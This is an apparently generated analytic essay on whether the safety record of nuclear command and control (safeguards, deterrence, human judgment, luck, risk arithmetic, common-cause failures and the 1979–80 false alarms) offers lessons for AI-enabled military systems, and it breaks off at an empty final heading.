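# Whether the lessons of nuclear survival carry over to automated and AI-enabled military systems

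## How nuclear forces are commanded and where militaries now use AI

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since then, leaders have considered nuclear use during crises, and there have been false alarms of attack. People who study this history variously credit the absence of nuclear use to safeguards, deterrence, human judgement, machines and procedures that limited the effects of human error, or luck.

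That disagreement now matters beyond nuclear weapons because armed forces are adopting AI-enabled military systems, in which software does part of the detecting, assessing, recommending or firing. This software has usually learned from data. The nuclear record can seem to support either keeping people in the chain or taking some of them out, depending on which explanation one accepts.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use, and sends or withholds the order. The American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Its designers had to meet two demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe as "always/never" in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control,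 and Communications (NC3) Operations*: a launch must always follow when the president orders one, and must never happen by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, since an extra check against accidental or unauthorized launch usually makes an ordered launch less certain. Many of the checks are human decision steps, points between detection and firing at which a person must make a judgment before the process continues.

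### From the sensor to the launch crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the American nuclear command chain step by step, drawing partly on interviews with former officials. Its designers planned mainly for a surprise missile attack. A large missile gives off a plume of heat as it climbs, which infrared satellites detect almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three places: NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch, radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland can detect the missiles in mid-flight. Infrared and radar work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false reading in one has a fair chance of not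 affecting the other.

Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then report how confident they are that the attack is real. This is the first human decision step, and a low-confidence report can stop the process, much as a Soviet duty officer ended an alarm in 1983 by reporting a malfunction. It is not entirely clear how firmly the rules require two sensors to agree. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that an American alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle's account suggests that the president could hear of a launch within minutes and order a strike before the radars had provided any data. Both may be true if the two-sensor rule governs the formal alert and nothing requires the president to wait for it.

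If the warning holds up, officers convene an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president. In a massive attack, they would skip most of these steps. The participants describe the threat and the options. Any of them can argue for waiting, but none has a veto. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. The brief also says that missiles from Russian territory need around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, assessment and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

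To discuss nuclear options, the president moves the conversation into a formal decision conference and confirms his identity with a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". He can choose a prepared strike from the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan, though only small strikes can be planned at short notice. He can also wait to see whether the missiles land. If he orders a strike, the Pentagon command center turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which takes around a minute to send.

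Launch crews check the launch order against codes kept in a locked safe. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready after about 15 minutes. Silo missiles can launch in two minutes. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of fifty missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

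Most of the opportunities to stop a launch come early. Before the president decides, several groups of people can halt the process just by doubting what they see. After the decision, the officers at the command center and the STRATCOM commander are the last people with enough information to object. They have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking questions. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The crews underground don't know why the order was given, and they are selected partly for their willingness to carry it out. Air Force Global Strike Command describes a screening programme that removes people more likely to launch without an order and people less likely to turn their keys when they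 receive one.

The process is this fast so that the president can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Silos cannot move, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find and form the core of the American second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer needs the quick launch of land-based missiles. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, makes the narrower claim that losing the silos would hurt most on an ordinary day, when the bombers are off alert and only some of the submarines are at sea. It would hurt much less, he says, once a crisis had led the president to ready the bombers and the other submarines. Defenders of launch on warning say that it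 adds to deterrence and that no president has to use it.

Machines have been part of this chain since its early years. In the late 1950s SAGE, one of the first computer networks, linked air-defence centres, and in 1961 the Air Force developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software makes an initial characterisation of threats from raw sensor data, tracks force readiness, lays out options for commanders and composes the launch message once a person has decided. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise describes a launch order that a human had to activate and machinery then delivered.

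The Soviet Union went further in automating nuclear command with a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, the system would detect a nuclear attack, query the General Staff and, if no answer came, pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets to transmit the launch order. People would still be at the end of the chain, but they would act without the decision from above that they would normally wait for. Specialists still dispute how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia has reportedly kept the system, and North Korea stated in 2022 that a strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command.

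### Military AI in late 2026

Most of what armies are now buying is either a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides, or an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, because a person who approves everything on a screen is still formally deciding. Weapons with very little human involvement are not new. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States told the United Nations in 2024 that many platforms already in common use fit that description.

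Most of the AI use that officials describe is decision support, and most of it is outside nuclear command. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It found some nuclear AI activity, for instance in cybersecurity, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. By then, the American military had used AI for intelligence and planning in its war with Iran, where the Maven targeting system had a large role.

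The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. The memo calls for an "AI-first" force and launches seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The forces are to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memo counts testing and certification among the possible barriers. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what a system does and what its users want. This position contrasts sharply with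 the "always/never" standard for nuclear weapons. The unclassified text does not mention nuclear weapons, although one project concerns deterrence.

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic and autonomous weapons across the services. It will be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), at the same organisational level as STRATCOM. Xinhua (2026) reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology.

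It is harder to establish how much AI has entered nuclear command itself, because so much of the system is secret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into the system. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration was already under way. Shanahan's claim looks too strong, because he quotes the STRATCOM commander, General Anthony Cotton, telling the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton has elsewhere described AI as central to modernising the system. Nobody has shown that a state has handed AI the decision to launch. AI is more likely to enter through early warning, where people still interpret what the machines detect. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*,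 Agahi (2026) reports that a Pentagon innovation unit plans technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

Official promises of human control do not settle how far militaries may use AI in nuclear command. The American policy of 2022 keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, and "informing" seems to include the warning stage. The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin of Stanford, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, complains that such commitments often leave unclear whether they apply to the assessment of warnings. No law binds the nuclear states to any form of human control.

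### Two settings, and a test for lessons

AI can affect the risk of nuclear war from inside nuclear command, by changing what the warning teams, the president or the crews see and do. It can also affect that risk from outside, through conventional forces that draw nuclear states into a fight. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report of a recent example of the second kind, from the Iran war. An American analyst working with AI misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when someone caught the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the episode "almost started a war". The reporting does not specify how the analyst used the AI, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed to the error. But no nuclear warning system was involved,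 and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch would not have applied.

Nuclear and conventional operations affect each other. Many American command systems serve both, and Shanahan worries that AI in neighbouring intelligence systems could shape a nuclear decision without the decision-maker knowing. Faster conventional war could also push a state towards launch on warning, for fear of losing before its leaders have time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the states least sure of their second-strike forces will take the most dangerous risks with AI.

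Most of the conditions of the nuclear past still hold inside nuclear command, including a small number of states and weapons that go unfired for decades. The worry there is that new software will weaken those conditions. In conventional forces, some of them may never have existed.

A lesson from a good record therefore carries over only if the cause of that record is present in the new setting. Suppose a village shop has left its till unattended for thirty years and lost nothing. If the reason is that every customer is a neighbour, an owner who does the same at a railway station will soon lose money. If the reason is a good lock on the till, the practice will work fairly well at the station too, as long as the till there has the same lock. And if thieves just never happened to walk in, thirty years without a theft is weak evidence that the practice was safe even in the village.

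## What eighty-one years without nuclear war can show

People who know the history well disagree about why there has been no nuclear war, and anyone asking whether the same cause is present in automated forces has to settle that first. All five main explanations, from safeguards to luck, are consistent with the absence of nuclear war, so that absence does little to show which is right.

### Five readings of the record

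The safeguards reading draws on high reliability theory, a school of research into organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices that these researchers recommend, including having several independent channels for communicating and deciding, letting the people closest to a problem act on it, training constantly, and learning from accidents and near misses. (A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe had a safeguard, a person or chance not stopped it.) The American command chain has some of these features, such as launch crews that work in pairs and two kinds of sensor.

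In *The limits of safety*, Scott Sagan compared this theory with the history of the American arsenal and was unconvinced. He contrasted it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff, if its parts interact in ways nobody foresees and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Sagan concluded that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that cover-ups and internal politics had limited what the military learned from its incidents.

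Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a Johns Hopkins volume, retells an incident that Sagan studied. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their usual ones. The normal safeguard on those weapons was missing when the risk was highest, and Sagan observes that the only remaining control was each pilot's discipline.

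*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a later failure, in August 2007, when an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Rules still in force required three different groups to verify what the missiles carried, but they did not. The Air Force had already identified similar lapses at least four times, which counts against the idea that it learns from near misses. A high reliability theorist could reply that no warhead exploded, so other layers of protection must have held. Still, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the theory's findings apply well to complex, high-risk systems. Sagan's evidence seems strong enough to show that single safeguards fail more often than their owners admit, but it is weaker on whether all the safeguards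 together would have failed.

The best-known advocate of the deterrence reading is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) summarises him as arguing that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Robert Jervis, cited by the think tank Defense Priorities, argued similarly that nuclear war is always possible but very unlikely, because everyone expects it to be so terrible. A threat that large can also deter leaders who misunderstand some of the details. *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (Weiner, 2023) points out that leaders who face annihilation don't need to calculate exactly what share of their population would die.

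Deterrence, unlike locks and careful officers, can explain why no leader has deliberately started a nuclear war. Many people expected one. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recalls the fear, early in the nuclear age, that nuclear war would come soon unless the weapons were banned or put under international control. Gavin notes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that eight more states have since built the bomb, and that nuclear-armed states have gone through many crises, and even wars, without using it.

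Weiner objects that believers in deterrence assume the causal link they need to prove. Her example is the nuclear alert that Vladimir Putin ordered in February 2022. Some observers count it as a success for deterrence because NATO sent no troops to Ukraine, while Weiner counts it as a failure because NATO sent more and more sophisticated weapons. Events that can be counted as either a success or a failure cannot test the theory. The theory also has an internal difficulty. Thomas Schelling, one of its founders, explained that a threat of mutual destruction becomes believable when it "leaves something to chance", meaning that neither side fully controls whether war follows. A policy that works by running some risk of losing control cannot eliminate that risk.

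Lewis and colleagues make the case for human judgment. They examine thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that individual decisions, often against protocol, prevented nuclear use on several occasions. The most famous is the Soviet officer's decision in 1983 to report a malfunction. President Kennedy made another on the day the U-2 got lost. Four days earlier, he and his advisers had agreed to attack the launch site if a Soviet missile in Cuba shot down an American plane. When a missile brought down a second U-2 and killed its pilot, Kennedy held back, which infuriated his military. Following the rule he had accepted in a calmer moment would have escalated the crisis, and he could still drop it.

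This evidence is limited because every known case ended without nuclear war, which guarantees that the people who stepped in have a perfect record. People also caused much of the danger. Five of the thirteen incidents grew out of escalating conflicts that leaders had started or failed to stop, and only a few came from faulty equipment.

High reliability theory treats well-trained people as a source of safety. On the view that machines and procedures have prevented nuclear war, people are instead the hazard, and locks, codes and rules contain them. This view has no theorist of Waltz's standing, but military organisations reason this way when something goes wrong. When it emerged in 2013 that American missile officers had slept on duty with the blast door open, the Air Force, according to Lewis and colleagues, insisted that other mechanisms had kept the missiles safe. The 1961 accident at Goldsboro,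 North Carolina, also gives this view some support. A bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and historians usually credit a single low-voltage switch with preventing a nuclear explosion.

This reading is more convincing about crews and warheads than about leaders, because no device in the command chain checks whether a president is sober. Hellman recounts that in October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger kept the British prime minister from speaking to President Nixon by telephone because Nixon was "loaded".

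Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to believe that both sides "absolutely lucked out" in 1962. In *Luck in war*, Hatfield (2013) contrasts this view with Donald Rumsfeld's claim that resolve and courage won the Cold War. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, is the leading scholar of nuclear luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argued that overconfidence in our control over nuclear weapons is itself a danger. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he offered what he called the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck.

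Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, builds on that work and defines luck as the gap in risk management. Something happens that the safeguards should have prevented, and it fails to escalate for reasons that nobody had planned or counted on. Nobody can calculate the odds of this kind of luck, as they could for the roll of a die. It also differs from high risk, though the literature sometimes confuses the two. An outcome that nobody controlled may still have been very likely to turn out well. The owner of the village shop with the unattended till had no control over whether thieves came by, but that alone does not tell us how many thieves there were. Sagan accepts that luck played a part in 1962 but warns against overstating it, since many other things shaped the result. Kalanyos objects that this makes luck too much like ordinary risk. Sagan's caution seems reasonable, though,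 because anyone who credits luck still has to show that the planned safeguards had failed.

### How close the close calls were

The human judgment reading and the luck reading both depend heavily on near misses, and Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, disputes how close these came to nuclear war. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons behaved prudently. He also found that the incidents ranged from not very close to very distant. He therefore rejects the claim that the world survived by luck.

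One answer is that the participants did not know how much danger they were in. The Americans who favoured invading Cuba in 1962 did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel them, a fact that became public in 1992. The nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines near the island became public in 2002. Even calm and careful people can start a war unintentionally if they lack facts like these. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) work through what would have followed if small details had been different, and find a higher risk of unintended escalation than most people assume. Such counterfactuals are hard to check, however, and someone with Tertrais's instincts could construct reassuring ones.

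Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents but declined to rate how close any of them came to nuclear war, because experts disagree too much. Time doesn't reliably settle such disputes, and recent events are no easier to judge. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Trump said it could have become "a bad nuclear war". The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* cites analysts from both countries who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or perceived one.

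Tertrais is probably right that popular accounts exaggerate some of the incidents. But he credits the good outcomes to human prudence, so he is closer to Lewis and colleagues than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both think people behaved well, but they disagree about how much depended on it. If Tertrais is right, the margin of safety was wide with those people in place, but that doesn't show how wide it would be without them.

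### Which readings can be true together

Most explanations for the absence of nuclear war can be true together, because they explain the absence of different kinds of war. Baum and colleagues describe a state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination has to cross before the state attacks. Deterrence keeps the inclination low in ordinary times. A false alarm can raise it suddenly by making leaders believe that an attack is already under way, and fear of retaliation then no longer restrains them in the same way. Avoiding war at that moment depends on a safeguard or a person exposing the mistake. Deterrence could therefore have prevented deliberate war while warning officers prevented accidental war.

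Human judgment and mechanical safeguards may also both have helped prevent nuclear war. A lock may have kept a bomb from detonating in an accident in 1961, and a person may have kept a false alarm from escalating in 1983. The disagreement is over which is more likely to fail at each point in the chain, and the answer may vary.

Luck is compatible with all the other explanations except in their strong forms, such as Waltz's claim that the probability of nuclear war is near zero, or the belief that the safeguards would have caught everything. Weiner himself holds that deterrence relies at least partly on luck.

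### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without nuclear war is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 81 years is (1 − *p*)^81. That is about 92% if the annual risk is 0.1%, 44% if it is 1%, and 8.5% if it is 3%.

So eighty-one years without nuclear war would be likely at an annual risk of 0.1% and unsurprising at 1%, although the second risk is ten times the first. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Yet the two risks have very different consequences. Hellman calculates that at 1% a year, a child born today with a lifespan of 85 years would more likely than not experience a nuclear war.

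The record rules out very high risks. If the risk were 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be only 5%, so 3.6% is the 95% upper bound. The data set no lower bound, since a risk of zero fits them perfectly. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, and counting from then would leave 71 years and raise the upper bound only slightly, to about 4.1%.

All of this assumes that the risk is constant, which nobody believes. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years he considers, though it was only 0.13% of the time. A tenth would make that month nearly eighty times as dangerous as the average one. Leaders, arsenals and the number of nuclear states have also changed. Hellman still uses a constant rate to look ahead, because nobody can tell when the next dangerous month will come.

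If the risk of nuclear war varies from year to year, the record of survival constrains only the total risk over the period. One crisis with a one-in-three chance of war, followed by eighty safe years, gives the same odds of survival as a steady risk of 0.5% a year. But in the first history, future risk depends almost entirely on whether such a crisis happens again and how people handle it. For either history, the past average may be a poor guide if a state changes how its forces work, for instance by automating them.

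Only survivors can examine the record, which further limits what it can show. Imagine a thousand worlds that each face a 3% risk of nuclear war every year. After 81 years, about 85 of them will have had no nuclear war. If war kills everyone in the other 915, every remaining historian will see a record without nuclear war, even though the risk was high. Pelopidas (2020) writes of a "survivability bias" in the scholarship on nuclear war.

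It is less clear how much to discount the record for this reason. If we added a thousand worlds with a risk of 0.1% a year, about 922 of them would have surviving historians. A historian who might be in any of the surviving worlds could reasonably bet on being in a safer one. But someone who considers only what a surviving historian would see in each world would conclude that peace doesn't help tell them apart, because historians in dangerous worlds see it too. The problem applies fully only to wars that would leave nobody to study them. A nuclear exchange that destroyed two cities would leave plenty of historians, so the absence of such exchanges is fairly ordinary evidence.

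### Counting the steps towards war

Hellman proposes using more of the data. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has landed on tails every time so far, but it also matters whether it dropped flat at once or teetered on its edge first. Engineers use this idea in probabilistic risk assessment, which can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. They break the catastrophe into a chain of steps, estimate how often each step leads to the next, and multiply these estimates.

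Hellman's main example is Concorde, which had never had a fatal crash before July 2000. In that crash, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Judged by crashes alone, Concorde would until then have seemed the safest airliner in the world, but Hellman argues that somebody who had looked at its tyre failures might have grounded it.

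He estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, meaning somewhere between a third of a percent and 3%. Counting in factors of ten, 1% is midway between 10%, which he considers too high given 66 years without nuclear use, and 0.1%, which he considers too low. A risk of 0.1% would imply that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. But one crisis on the scale of 1962 in 66 years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

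The lower limit depends on how dangerous such a crisis is, and participants in the 1962 crisis disagreed about that. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. If Kennedy's lower figure is right for every such crisis, the chance of surviving fifteen of them is about 0.2%. With Bundy's figure it is 86%, and Hellman's argument against 0.1% a year fails. The estimate therefore depends on how close such crises come to war, the dispute Tertrais raised. Hellman acknowledges that his method is rough and wants to refine it through expert elicitation, the subject of another chapter in the Johns Hopkins volume. Specialists would give probability distributions, rather than single guesses, for how often major crises occur and how often one leads to war.

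Pelopidas and his colleague Kjølv Egeland think this is a mistake. In OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, they argue that risk analysis requires knowledge and foresight that nobody can have about such a secretive and contingent field, and that it encourages overconfidence. They also point out that governments have used talk of reducing risk to justify both cutting arsenals and building new weapons. Their scepticism about the final number seems right. But Hellman's method is useful even without a number, because listing the steps that could lead to war helps identify failures that happen too often, which are a problem whatever the exact chance of war.

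### What a near miss is evidence of

People can read a near miss as proof that a system works or as a sign of weakness, a difficulty that Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes in aviation. Goldsboro can also be read both ways. The safeguards worked because the switch held, but only that one switch prevented a detonation, and Weiner writes that the bombs "probably should have detonated".

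Deciding between these views first requires knowing what would have happened in a close call if nothing had intervened. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics tries to record this for aviation. It separates near collisions that the aircraft escaped by chance, those in which a pilot's action probably prevented a crash, and those in which the aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway. A fourth category covers incidents with too little evidence to classify.

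Many nuclear incidents belong in that last category. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. According to others, which Baum and colleagues also cite, Arkhipov helped calm the captain down but the submarine never came close to firing. Arkhipov may therefore have prevented the use of a nuclear weapon, or there may have been little danger of it. Hellman suggests a 25% chance that the torpedo could have been used, but this estimate relies on the accounts in which Arkhipov refused to allow a launch.

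It also matters how many barriers were left and whether the one that held would hold again. A false alarm that a duty officer dismisses, with several more people still to consult before anyone can launch, is less worrying than one that reaches the last person in the chain. The dismissal reflects a safeguard in the system if most officers in the same position would have done the same, but if only an unusual officer would have, it was luck that such an officer was on duty.

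The record is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the chain begins. If warning teams had received a thousand false alerts and correctly dismissed them all, this would be good evidence that the teams work, with a 95% upper bound on their failure rate of about 0.3% per alert, as long as future alerts resemble past ones. If they had received ten false alerts and passed one upwards as real, their observed failure rate would be 10%. The public mostly learns about the alarming cases, not the total number of alerts. Lewis and colleagues complain that nuclear states keep most of their incident data secret, whereas airlines publish enough for outsiders to analyse their accidents in depth.

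### What each reading predicts under automation

Suppose a nuclear state kept the same weapons, rivals and strategy, but had software do most of the detecting, assessing and transmitting. On the safeguards reading, the result would depend on whether the software adds an independent check, which should reduce the number of false alarms that get far, or replaces several checks with a single program, which should increase it. Sagan and Perrow would expect fewer everyday mistakes and, on rare occasions, an unforeseen failure that spreads too quickly to stop.

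Waltz's version of deterrence predicts that automation would do little to change the risk of deliberate attack, since retaliation would be just as terrible. Automation might even make the threat of retaliation more believable. But fear restrains leaders only while they make the decisions, and software responding to a false alarm does not fear the consequences. Schelling's version is less comforting, because automation would leave more of the outcome to chance.

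If human judgment prevented nuclear war, automation might leave the number of false alarms unchanged but let more of them escalate further. If machines and procedures prevented it, automation should lead to fewer sleeping crews, mislaid warheads and unauthorised acts, at least where the software can only block an action. A state could test these predictions without a war by running past and simulated alarms through its systems with and without automation and comparing how far each alarm gets.

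The luck reading supports no such forecast. The 81 years without nuclear war occurred under the old system, and if nobody understands why that system avoided war, nobody can tell whether the new one has kept whatever prevented it.

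## Independent checks compared with shared software

Layered checks protect as well as the safeguards reading claims only if they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss one false warning in 100. If their failures are unrelated, only one false warning in a million will get past all three (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if one source of bad data misleads all three, the second and third checks add no protection.

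Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. They often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that a single check fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the checks. The chance that three checks fail together is then roughly

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]^3

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers three separate failures that coincide by chance. If *p* is 1/100 and β is 1/10, the first term is one in 1,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The three checks together therefore miss about one false warning in 1,000, a thousand times as many as independent checks would.

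A fourth check of the same kind would leave that figure almost unchanged. Making every check ten times as reliable would reduce it to about one in 10,000, as would cutting β from 10% to 1%. Adding a poor check that misses one false warning in ten would have the same effect, as long as it fails independently of the others. A mediocre check can therefore help more than another excellent one that shares the existing checks' weaknesses.

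The value of β is hard to know in advance because checks that look separate on paper may share something nobody has noticed. Some of these connections became apparent in the American warning system in 1979 and 1980.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four command posts watched for a Soviet attack: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon command center, and a backup in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and some of the radars sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. Officers outside NORAD could therefore see a submarine missile attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. In the eighteen months to June 1980, the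 command posts conferred 147 times about possible threats to North America and held four conferences at the next level, which includes senior officers. They had never held the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its computers got into the live warning display. The same missiles appeared on screens at several command posts, so the warning did not seem to be a local glitch (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). A Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

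In a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), defence secretary Harold Brown wrote that officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the sensors did not support NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the screen. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to a later account by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown was writing partly to reassure Carter, so he may have understated how long it took to identify the false alarm.

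According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the failure was more complicated than newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received one because of a lack of funds. Afterwards the government spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Brown assured Carter that an incident of this kind could not happen again, but a different fault caused the next alarms within seven months.

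NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On May 28 false missile warnings appeared at two command posts for about six seconds, and the officers there took no action.

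*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC soon had the engines shut down. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

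The Pentagon duty officer convened a conference at 2:39, and NORAD judged the data false within about a minute. Even so, at 2:49 he moved to a higher-level conference. Hart and Goldwater write that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference also triggered measures to protect the command system, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

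On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning recurred. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although NORAD had already traced one false attack to its own equipment. NORAD formally rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. A minute before he planned to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the time of the calls fits June 3, 1980 better.

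Crews had three reasons to disbelieve the June display, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third reasons depended on the chip failing at random. In November the simulated attack was realistic and the screens agreed, but their agreement confirmed nothing because they all showed the same data. A fault that corrupts every display in the same way is harder to detect, and only the separate sensors exposed this one.

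Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The sensor evidence supports the senators, since satellites and radars contradicted every one of these warnings. The procedures worked less well than the sensors. In June the officers recognised the error within minutes but then took half an hour to end the alarm, about as long as a Soviet missile would have needed to arrive.

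### What the human layers had in common

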